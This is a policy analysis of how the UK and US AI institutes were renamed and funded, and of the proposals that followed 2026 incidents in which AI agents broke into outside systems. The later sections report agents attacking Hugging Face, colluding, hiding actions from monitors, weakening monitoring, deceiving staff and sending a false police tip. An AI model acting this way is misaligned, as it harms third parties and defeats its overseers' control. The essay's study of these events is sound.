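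A long document can outweigh a short one in a simple count, so Schiff also calculated each label's share within each document. Suppose a long report mentions workforce training 90 times and bias 10 times, while a short statement of principles mentions training once and bias four times. Bias makes up 13 per cent of the pooled mentions, but its average share across the two documents is 45 per cent.

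Almost every document discussed ethics (57, compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for international competition). But innovation was the most frequent of the three themes in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and international competition in four. Officials tended to mention ethics in introductions and mission statements, and less often in specific proposals. They also often treated it as a means to something else. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that people might be slower to adopt a system they suspected of bias.

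The most common problem in the documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. Bias and fairness appeared in 41 documents, but often in passing. Together with inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values, they made up about 16 per cent of the problems mentioned.

AI incidents barely featured, with only 10 of the 63 documents mentioning any scandal, disaster or protest, although wrongful arrests after facial recognition and self-driving car crashes had been in the news. Schiff also reports that nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events in the documents were traditional, but this partly reflects his definition, which was much looser than Birkland's and covered technical advances and companies' adoption of AI, few of which were sudden or harmful. The count of 10 documents doesn't depend on that definition.

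Schiff did all the coding himself, so we don't know how closely a second reader would have agreed with him. His documents came mainly from executive agencies, so a scandal could have influenced legislators without appearing in them. He suggests that officials preferred problems with a technical fix, and that agencies interpreted ethics in terms of their existing responsibilities. The road-safety agency could take up the safety of driverless cars, but not inequality. An institute that tests advanced models is likely to be selective in the same way.

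### What the new names changed on paper

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced AISI's name change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from".

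The American wording changed in two steps. In March 2025 NIST sent a revised agreement to the companies, universities and other members of the institute's research consortium. According to Wired, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the institute's new name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint about "censorship and regulations" and lists the centre's new tasks. The table compares the two remits.

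| Problem | Britain from February 2025 | United States from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Named as a focus | Named as a focus |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named as a focus | Named as a focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Given a new criminal misuse team | Not listed |
| Foreign models | AISI to test models from any country | CAISI to look for back doors and hostile influence, and to track rivals' progress |
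| Bias | Excluded and left to other programmes | Not listed |
| Freedom of speech | Excluded | Not listed, though Lutnick attacked "censorship" |
| Models that act against their operators | Kept | Not listed, except as covert behaviour in rivals' systems |

Much of the content of these remits predates 2025. Before the American institute was renamed, NIST had drafted guidance on the misuse of AI, with separate appendices on chemical and biological risks and on cyber attacks. The paper that introduced the British institute in 2023 included dangerous capabilities, loss of control and effects on society among its priorities. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the renaming that its focus had been on security "from the start". Cyber attacks and weapons were therefore already in the remits and became more prominent in 2025. The clearer additions were criminal misuse in Britain and rivals' models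 in the United States.

The change also brought real losses, since "safety" had covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society, as TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but this is hard to reconcile with the list, in the same press release, of what it would no longer focus on. Both could be true if AISI had done little work on bias in the first place.

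The American change of autumn 2026 was much closer to pure relabelling. On 29 September President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, telling the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). The new term has the same legal definition as the old one, although Trump also asked officials to propose a new definition (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Apart from the terminology, the six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of June 2025.

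The new term can still distort studies of funding. AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, so a future reader might think a grant for "SI security" is about such a system. A search of federal documents for "AI safety" will also find fewer results after September 2026, regardless of what happens to the research. NIH's change in counting method in 2008 caused a similar false drop in reported spending on ageing.

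### What AISI and its partners funded

After its renaming, AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the maximum grant as £200,000, so the fund could support at least 25 projects. Hogarth described alignment and human oversight as two of the main open questions in technical AI safety, which suggests that both stayed on the agenda after the renaming.

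The Alignment Project, the larger fund that AISI leads, announced grants in early 2026. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four of the 60 projects, all at Canadian universities. Each of the four receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The table sorts the Challenge Fund's stated themes and these four projects by Lin and colleagues' distinction between security (deliberate attacks) and safety (unintended harm).

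| Research question | Fund | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| How to stop people misusing AI | Challenge Fund | Security |
| How to protect critical systems from failure | Challenge Fund | Either, depending on the cause of the failure |
| How people can oversee autonomous systems | Challenge Fund | Safety |
| How society can withstand new threats from AI | Challenge Fund | Either |
| Whether game theory can guarantee limits on misbehaviour when several agents work together | Alignment Project | Safety |
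| Whether corrective training can be trusted to remove unwanted behaviour | Alignment Project | Safety |
| How models learn, studied with simulated physics data | Alignment Project | Basic research |
| How to estimate the rate of very rare failures | Alignment Project | Both |

The project on rare failures shows why the last label is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure, yet 100 million uses by the public would produce about 100 failures. The same statistical method applies whether the failure is a jailbreak, in which a user tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, or a harmful act that nobody asked for.

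None of the four Canadian projects is about weapons, crime or foreign models. The project on groups of agents is close in subject to what happened at Hugging Face, but it predates the disclosure by five months. The private fund for multi-agent research also predates the disclosure.

These projects are good evidence that alignment research continued under an institute with "security" in its name. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the name, because their money came through the research programme of Canada's AI institute, which still had "safety" in its title, and because four Canadian projects are a poor sample of 60. The Alignment Project itself is stronger evidence, since AISI launched it solely to fund alignment research in July 2025, five months after the renaming.

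The table does not include bias, but that alone does not show that other research displaced it. Kyle's letter names the programmes that were to deal with bias but gives no amounts, so it does not show whether they made up for the loss.

### What CAISI published

Before its renaming, the American institute published tests of two American models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It ran the tests jointly with AISI in late 2024, and they covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities and software development. Since then, its best-known published assessments have been of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek in 2025, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro (which NIST dates to April 2026) and one of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

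CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released on 16 June. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, in general abilities and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber abilities. NIST (2026) added that the model seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run their own copy can still get round its safeguards.

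Safety institutes commonly tested cyber capability and safeguards, so the subjects of the tests changed less than the nationality of the models. Unlike the earlier tests, the reports on Chinese models also measure how far the United States is ahead of China, its main rival. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas as the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. Most of these were already familiar from the documents of 2016 to 2020 that Schiff studied.

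But the centre also does work that its published reports don't cover. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to reflect the administration's priorities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that testing and research had continued much as before. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on models at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer, a year after "safety" was removed from the centre's name.

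Outsiders can see much less of CAISI's testing than of AISI's. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, since it has less than a third of AISI's staff, or the companies may have reported its findings only to the government.

Some of CAISI's other publications deal with problems that the June 2025 remit does not mention. In March 2026 NIST (2026) published the centre's report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a review of earlier research. Many of those the centre consulted wanted more guidance on tracking incidents. The centre's research blog has also covered agents that cheat on evaluations, which is an alignment problem.

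The official guidance that most closely matches the summer's incidents is a set of ten voluntary practices for AI developers, issued in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they apply when agents act without instruction and undermine the controls that keep them within a task. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, stop it, confirm that the agents are contained before work resumes, and notify the government. NIST presented the document as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and it had held a workshop on the subject in May 2026. Work on the guidance therefore began before the incidents, though they may have sped it up or shaped it.

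This guidance also shows how a security agency is likely to treat an alignment problem. It adapts a framework for handling cyber intrusions, so it helps a company detect and contain a misbehaving agent but does not explain why the agent misbehaved. An institute can therefore respond to an incident promptly and within its remit without researching the cause.

### Whether security language narrowed the agenda or protected it

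Critics at the time thought the new names reflected a smaller ambition. Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, a critic of the British change objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias from the institute's scope, and worried about the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies, worried instead that the government would use advanced models for national security, where their weaknesses could themselves be dangerous. It took AISI's partnership with defence scientists as a sign of this.

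Others thought the institutes had kept doing the work that mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the American institute's "core mission" had continued under a new name, thanks to support from both parties. On this view, officials made the work acceptable to governments that distrusted talk of "safety" when they called it "security", and alignment researchers could continue their work.

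The evidence supports the critics on bias and wider social effects, and in Britain the government announced the change itself. On alignment, the British evidence supports the optimists, since AISI opened a dedicated fund within months. The American evidence is more mixed. CAISI kept its specialists and continued testing, but its stated priorities include little about models that act on their own, and its published assessments shifted towards competition with China.

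It is harder to tell whether security language protected the budgets. The best evidence that it did comes from the United States. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to cancel university grants that included work on bias, but when it renamed the testing institute in June, it left the institute's funding unchanged at $10 million a year. However, testing for weapons and cyber risks had supporters in both parties, and might have survived under any name. In Britain, ministers had less need to protect AISI from hostile colleagues, and eight months after renaming it they planned a small cut in its yearly funding. At most, the language helped the institutes survive, and the later increase in British funding needs another explanation.

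In a fairer test, two coders would sort each institute's projects from before and after the renaming by the problem they address, using only titles and summaries with the dates and the institute's name removed. If the problems were much the same in both periods, the change would mostly be in the labels. The coders could start from Schiff's categories, but they would need to separate research into why models misbehave from research into how to contain them.

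### Who controls CAISI's findings

An institute's remit matters less if officials above it decide what it can publish. CAISI's troubles in 2026 began well before the summer's disclosures. In April it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House had him removed four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer is not a neutral observer of CAISI, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. However, other news organisations have reported Burns's removal and the halt to publication.

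Despite the halt, CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. The report is dated 8 July, so it was not left over from before June. The administration may have objected only to reports on American models, but a single exception is not enough to establish that. Officials may instead have approved reports case by case.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped. By November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News said the centre had stopped publishing its research, although the incident practices had come out in October. The missing publications are therefore mainly public reports on how particular models performed. The centre also had no permanent leader. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

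Secrecy has spread beyond CAISI. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a June 2026 order under which the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, and details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. But researchers cannot check a benchmark they have never seen, and funders cannot use it to tell which problems need more work.

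In the same Associated Press report, two former officials who spoke anonymously said that officials had asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that a centre closer to the president might become more prominent and get more money.

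That argument is plausible, because CAISI's distance from the White House had not made it influential. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline with export controls, and that its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. AISI, by contrast, is close to political leaders, and this has evidently not prevented it from getting money or producing visible findings. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It received £120 million in October, and the companies still credit it in their own publications with finding vulnerabilities.

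Funding can also come with instructions. The White House budget office, for example, made NIAID pay for anthrax vaccine work out of existing grants. CAISSI would have less protection than NIAID had, since no law yet establishes it or defines its duties. Any extra money from the new arrangement should appear in the final spending law for fiscal 2027. The effect on the centre's independence will be easier to judge from what it publishes. A critical assessment of a leading American model would be much stronger evidence against the fear of suppression than another report on a Chinese model, which would add very little.

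## Competing explanations of the 2026 incidents and the proposals attached to them

Between July and December 2026, legislators, companies and campaigners offered at least eight explanations of why AI agents had broken into other people's computers. Almost all came with a remedy, as Stone's work on blame would predict. Several of the explanations can be true at once, since a careless company can run a badly isolated test on a model it does not understand. But the remedies compete for the same political attention, and few would fund research into why the agents behaved as they did.

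| Explanation | Offered by | Remedy | Research it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers lost control of their systems | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Federal power to order a shutdown | None directly |
| Outside checks were too weak | Senator Mark Warner; Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Government testing and independent audits | Testing methods, at most |
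| Companies set up their tests wrongly | Anthropic and, in part, OpenAI | Better isolated tests | Containment and monitoring |
| Companies are moving too fast | AI company employees; Dario Amodei of Anthropic | A coordinated slowdown | Tools for pacing development |
| The greater danger is losing to China | President Trump | Voluntary measures and rapid development | AI capabilities |
| Public science has too little money | Suresh Garimella, a university president | $3 billion a year for the Genesis Mission | AI for scientific discovery |
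| Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliable | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal research programmes | Interpretability, robustness and alignment |
| Companies ran their systems badly | Glyn Moody, the Brennan Center and watchdog groups | Investigations and binding rules | None directly |

### Loss of control, weak checks and badly run tests

Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that would justify an order, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions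 from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The department could also intervene if unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Its orders would have to be proportionate, so it might begin by telling a company to disable a single capability.

The bill's sponsors presented it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the company must offer the system to outsiders. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that agents on another company's servers have left the test. The attack may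 also have met the second condition, because Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) identifies the other model involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had begun offering the GPT-5.6 family to vetted partners in June.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected the idea that control had been lost. He told the magazine Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face or to cooperate with agents it was trying to keep apart, so Thierer's account explains only part of what happened. He also worried that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing to be safer. That objection applies to most safety rules, and it would be stronger if companies had been competing on safety before July.

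Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, wanted more outside scrutiny. Their FRONTIER Act, also introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill grew out of the pair's June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have required an audit every six months with full access to a company's records, staff and systems.

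Such an audit could have caught the problem at OpenAI, though probably not in time. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between its agents to 12 May, and the attack began on 11 July. An audit every six months, on a date unrelated to these events, would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling in those 60 days. The auditor would also have had to understand the messages, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do in early July.

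Industry had its own reasons to support the package. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the June draft's supporters. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, so a company could accept the audits and still benefit overall.

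Warner preferred testing by government agencies, as do Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Their American AI Security Act of 10 November would make such testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would get access to a model before its release and have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities useful in cyber attacks or in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

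Testing before release does little to address these incidents, because most of the damage came from tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack, and AISI, a government tester, had its own incident two weeks later. More testing of this kind would also create more opportunities for a break-in, unless the NSA can isolate agents better than these organisations did. The benefit of such testing would be to prevent harm after release.

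The companies themselves put more weight on how they had set up the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left its models connected to the internet. Blaming the setup suits a developer, because a wrong network setting is easier to correct, and less alarming to customers, than a model with the wrong aims. The explanation is also partly true, since an agent without an internet connection cannot attack anyone's website. Three federal agencies followed the same logic in the voluntary practices they issued on 16 October, asking developers to limit agents' access to networks and to keep monitoring systems out of their reach.

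Later disclosures are harder to explain in this way. On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing ordinary coding work inside the company had tried to deceive staff and had weakened its monitoring systems. Better containment of hacking tests would not have stopped those attempts at deception. On 9 October Anthropic had revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas, sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee on a state website (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The website held voter data that Georgia already makes public, so little harm followed.

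### Moving too fast or falling behind China

In late July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition known as "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, so that people would have time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The petition sought to make a slowdown or halt possible, not to halt development immediately. This requires research, for instance into how one country could verify that another had slowed down.

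In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise the same day, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not promise access.

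Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with their bill of 23 September, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that the ban would extend to systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, that could cover models already in use, since agents in AISI's exercise had invented identities to deceive a software maintainer.

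Opponents questioned the motives behind these warnings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, called Coxon's statements a coordinated operation to frighten the public, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cyber-security industry (both in Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Their motives are also open to question, since Sacks invests in technology and Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would break competition law.

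A slowdown that everyone joined might well protect the companies already in front, but it would also be costly for them. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are difficult to dismiss as publicity. Employees who signed the petition presumably stood to lose if their employers' growth slowed.

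In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that was narrower than Amodei's essay. It would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Nothing disclosed in 2026 came close to causing that much harm, although a court would consider the risk and not just past damage. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would override some state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then promised to revise the clause on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

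Asked in September about human extinction, Trump said he had no such concerns but worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". He has repeatedly argued that the main danger is a Chinese lead. On this view, anything that delays American companies makes the country less safe, and even a serious break-in is a reason to fix the problem quickly and carry on. He did not offer a rival technical explanation.

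The White House did not apply this reasoning consistently. In June, before the disclosures, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use, then lifted them at the end of the month. Its voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, finalised in August, exempts every model that anyone can download and run, however capable. The exemption includes Chinese models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which a government worried mainly about China might have been expected to review first.

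Supporters of open-weight models, which users can download, drew a different lesson from the same attack. Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain OpenAI's agents. On 27 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others formed an alliance to build open security tools, and Nvidia cited the episode as evidence that defenders need them. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. Gottheimer has sponsored a bill that would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices, which would deny federal agencies the kind of tool that Hugging Face used.

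### Two requests for research money

On 10 August, Suresh Garimella, president of the University of Arizona, used the Hugging Face attack to argue for more federal spending on AI. In the Washington Examiner article *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026), he asked Congress to give the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI-for-science programme, the $1.2 billion the administration had requested for fiscal 2027 and at least $3 billion a year from 2028. The article disclosed that he chairs the department's advisory subcommittee on the programme.

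He argues that even leading companies struggle to control their systems, so government laboratories and universities should help build AI with security and validation included from the start. That is reasonable, but the money would connect supercomputers, experimental facilities and datasets, and pay large teams to work on subjects such as fusion, critical minerals and biology. He sets aside none of it for studying why agents escape. If Congress reserved 1 per cent of the $3 billion for that purpose, it would provide $30 million, three times CAISI's annual budget. Without such a condition, the programme could receive all the money he requested without addressing the problem in his headline.

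The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a more closely matched request. In ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, Aaron Dorshow argued that what was missing was assurance science, the study of how to make AI systems reliable and to find, assess and manage their risks. It includes alignment, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Engineers can inspect ordinary software line by line, but OpenAI never wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so it had no faulty line to remove.

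Dorshow's case for public money rests on a market failure. A company that discovers how to make AI reliable pays the whole cost of the research, while rivals and the public share the benefit. Competition also pushes companies to spend on more capable models first, and the research is so hard that even a willing company may make little progress. Dorshow therefore argued that Congress should fund research programmes, beginning with the Reliable AI Research Act. He also pointed to AI Forge, a new programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as a sign that the administration already accepted part of the argument.

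The opposing case is that companies already have reasons to pay for safety research. A pause in training or a cancelled release is expensive, and OpenAI had both in one month. Those losses should encourage it to spend on reliability, though probably less than would be best for everyone else, because others bear some of the harm. Access may be a larger obstacle than funding. ARI cites research funded by the National Institutes of Health, which increased patents without displacing private investment, but a biologist with a grant can usually study a microbe without a company's permission. A university team studying the Hugging Face attack would need OpenAI's models or logs, so a grant programme might achieve little unless Congress also secured access to them.

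### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Most press reports said that agents had gone "rogue". Moody, writing for the technology site Techdirt, called this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The word also implies that the machine was at fault, when people at OpenAI had chosen to run the test, reduce the safeguards and connect the agents to other systems. Moody conceded that it was hard to avoid human terms when describing agents that gave up their own tasks to help the group.

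Public interest groups focused on the companies' decisions. More than 50 of them, including Public Citizen, asked Congress to investigate the attack. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) called for an inquiry into "systemic failures" aimed at regulation, though the title still used "rogue", the word Moody disliked. These groups campaign against large technology companies and would gain influence from an inquiry, but they were not asking for funding for themselves.

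There is good evidence for their view, at least about OpenAI. Its leaders missed warning signs, and the *New York Times* reported in September that executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, their safeguards and their marketing. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

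In Stone's terms this is a story of negligence, and standards and liability follow naturally from it. But it explains only why nobody stopped the agents, not why hundreds of them worked together or hid what they were doing. Heavy penalties would give a company a strong reason to find out, but they might also give it a reason to look less hard for incidents it would have to report. Several of the 2026 disclosures came from reviews that companies had begun themselves.

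### Whether the proposals came first

One way to tell whether incidents create or revive proposals is to find the earliest version of each proposal's main measure. The table lists these versions for measures that people promoted, or could easily connect with the incidents, after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

| Measure | Earlier version | Version after 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | California's SB 1047, 2024 | AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July |
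| Independent audits | Great American AI Act, 4 June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, 23 July |
| Federal testing before release | White House order, drafted in May and signed on 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | American AI Security Act, 10 November (compulsory) |
| A slowdown | Future of Life Institute's open letter, March 2023 | Employees' petition, July; Amodei's essay, September |
| More money for AI in science | Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Garimella's article, 10 August |
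| Rapid-response group in Congress | None identified | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, November |

Most of the measures existed before the incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that the June draft already included licensed auditors, daily fines and a definition of catastrophic risk that covered harmful autonomous action. Among think tanks, the Federation of American Scientists already had a plan for an enlarged CAISI, and the Center for a New American Security had published its report in November 2025.

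The White House's voluntary review also began earlier. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that officials were drafting the order in May and connects it with Anthropic's April briefing on its latest models. After Trump signed the order in June, Amodei responded by proposing compulsory third-party testing, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

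Some measures look like responses to the attack only because of when they became public. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the White House unveiled Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws that AI models discover. On 17 July, one day after the disclosure and four days before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models.

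The result of the test depends on how similar the earlier version has to be. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required a shutdown capability for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Kill Switch Act uses the same threshold. But SB 1047 was a state bill with different sponsors and no role for Homeland Security. If a loose resemblance is enough, nearly every proposal will have a predecessor, and incidents will appear to create nothing new. If the earlier version must have the same sponsors and the same main clause, the Kill Switch Act is new. Even then, its sponsors may have started work before OpenAI's admission. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill, and those had worried officials since the spring.

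The incidents may have had more effect on how demanding the proposals were. Gottheimer's bill would make the June order's voluntary measures compulsory. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws, whereas the original would have blocked new state obligations more broadly. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement.

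But Trahan also had an electoral reason to rewrite the bill. Democrats had won both houses of Congress sixteen days earlier, so she would need fewer Republican votes in the next Congress. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. The election therefore probably explains the clause on state laws better than the Hugging Face attack does. The wider incident reporting is easier to connect to the attack, and the audits of self-improvement are easier to connect to the September warnings from Coxon and Amodei.

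### What the proposals had achieved by December

The explanations whose proposals placed the fewest demands on companies led to official action soonest. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord takes much from the proposals of legislators who blamed weak checks, but signing is voluntary. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

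Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. One of his three deputies, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Ferguson's involvement in both efforts could bring useful evidence to the assessment, but it could also expose the investigation to political pressure.

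By the beginning of December, Congress had passed none of the bills described here. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted a vote before the new Congress met on 3 January. Trahan had published a summary of her rewritten bill but not its text. The new House caucus, which Moran chairs with two Democrats, had more than two dozen members and planned to assess the causes of future incidents quickly. A caucus can brief legislators and draft bills, but it cannot compel testimony or spend public money on research.

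The incoming Democratic majority promised investigations, but its leaders were arguing over who would run them. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some future committee heads were lobbying against one because it would take work from their own committees. A special committee could hear evidence about control, security and company conduct together. If the existing committees run the investigations instead, Homeland Security is likely to hear mainly about shutdowns and Energy and Commerce mainly about audits. Each may then settle on the explanation that fits its powers.

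California had already acted on 9 September, when Newsom signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the incidents may have helped these proposals too, but did not create them.

### Problems without a sponsor

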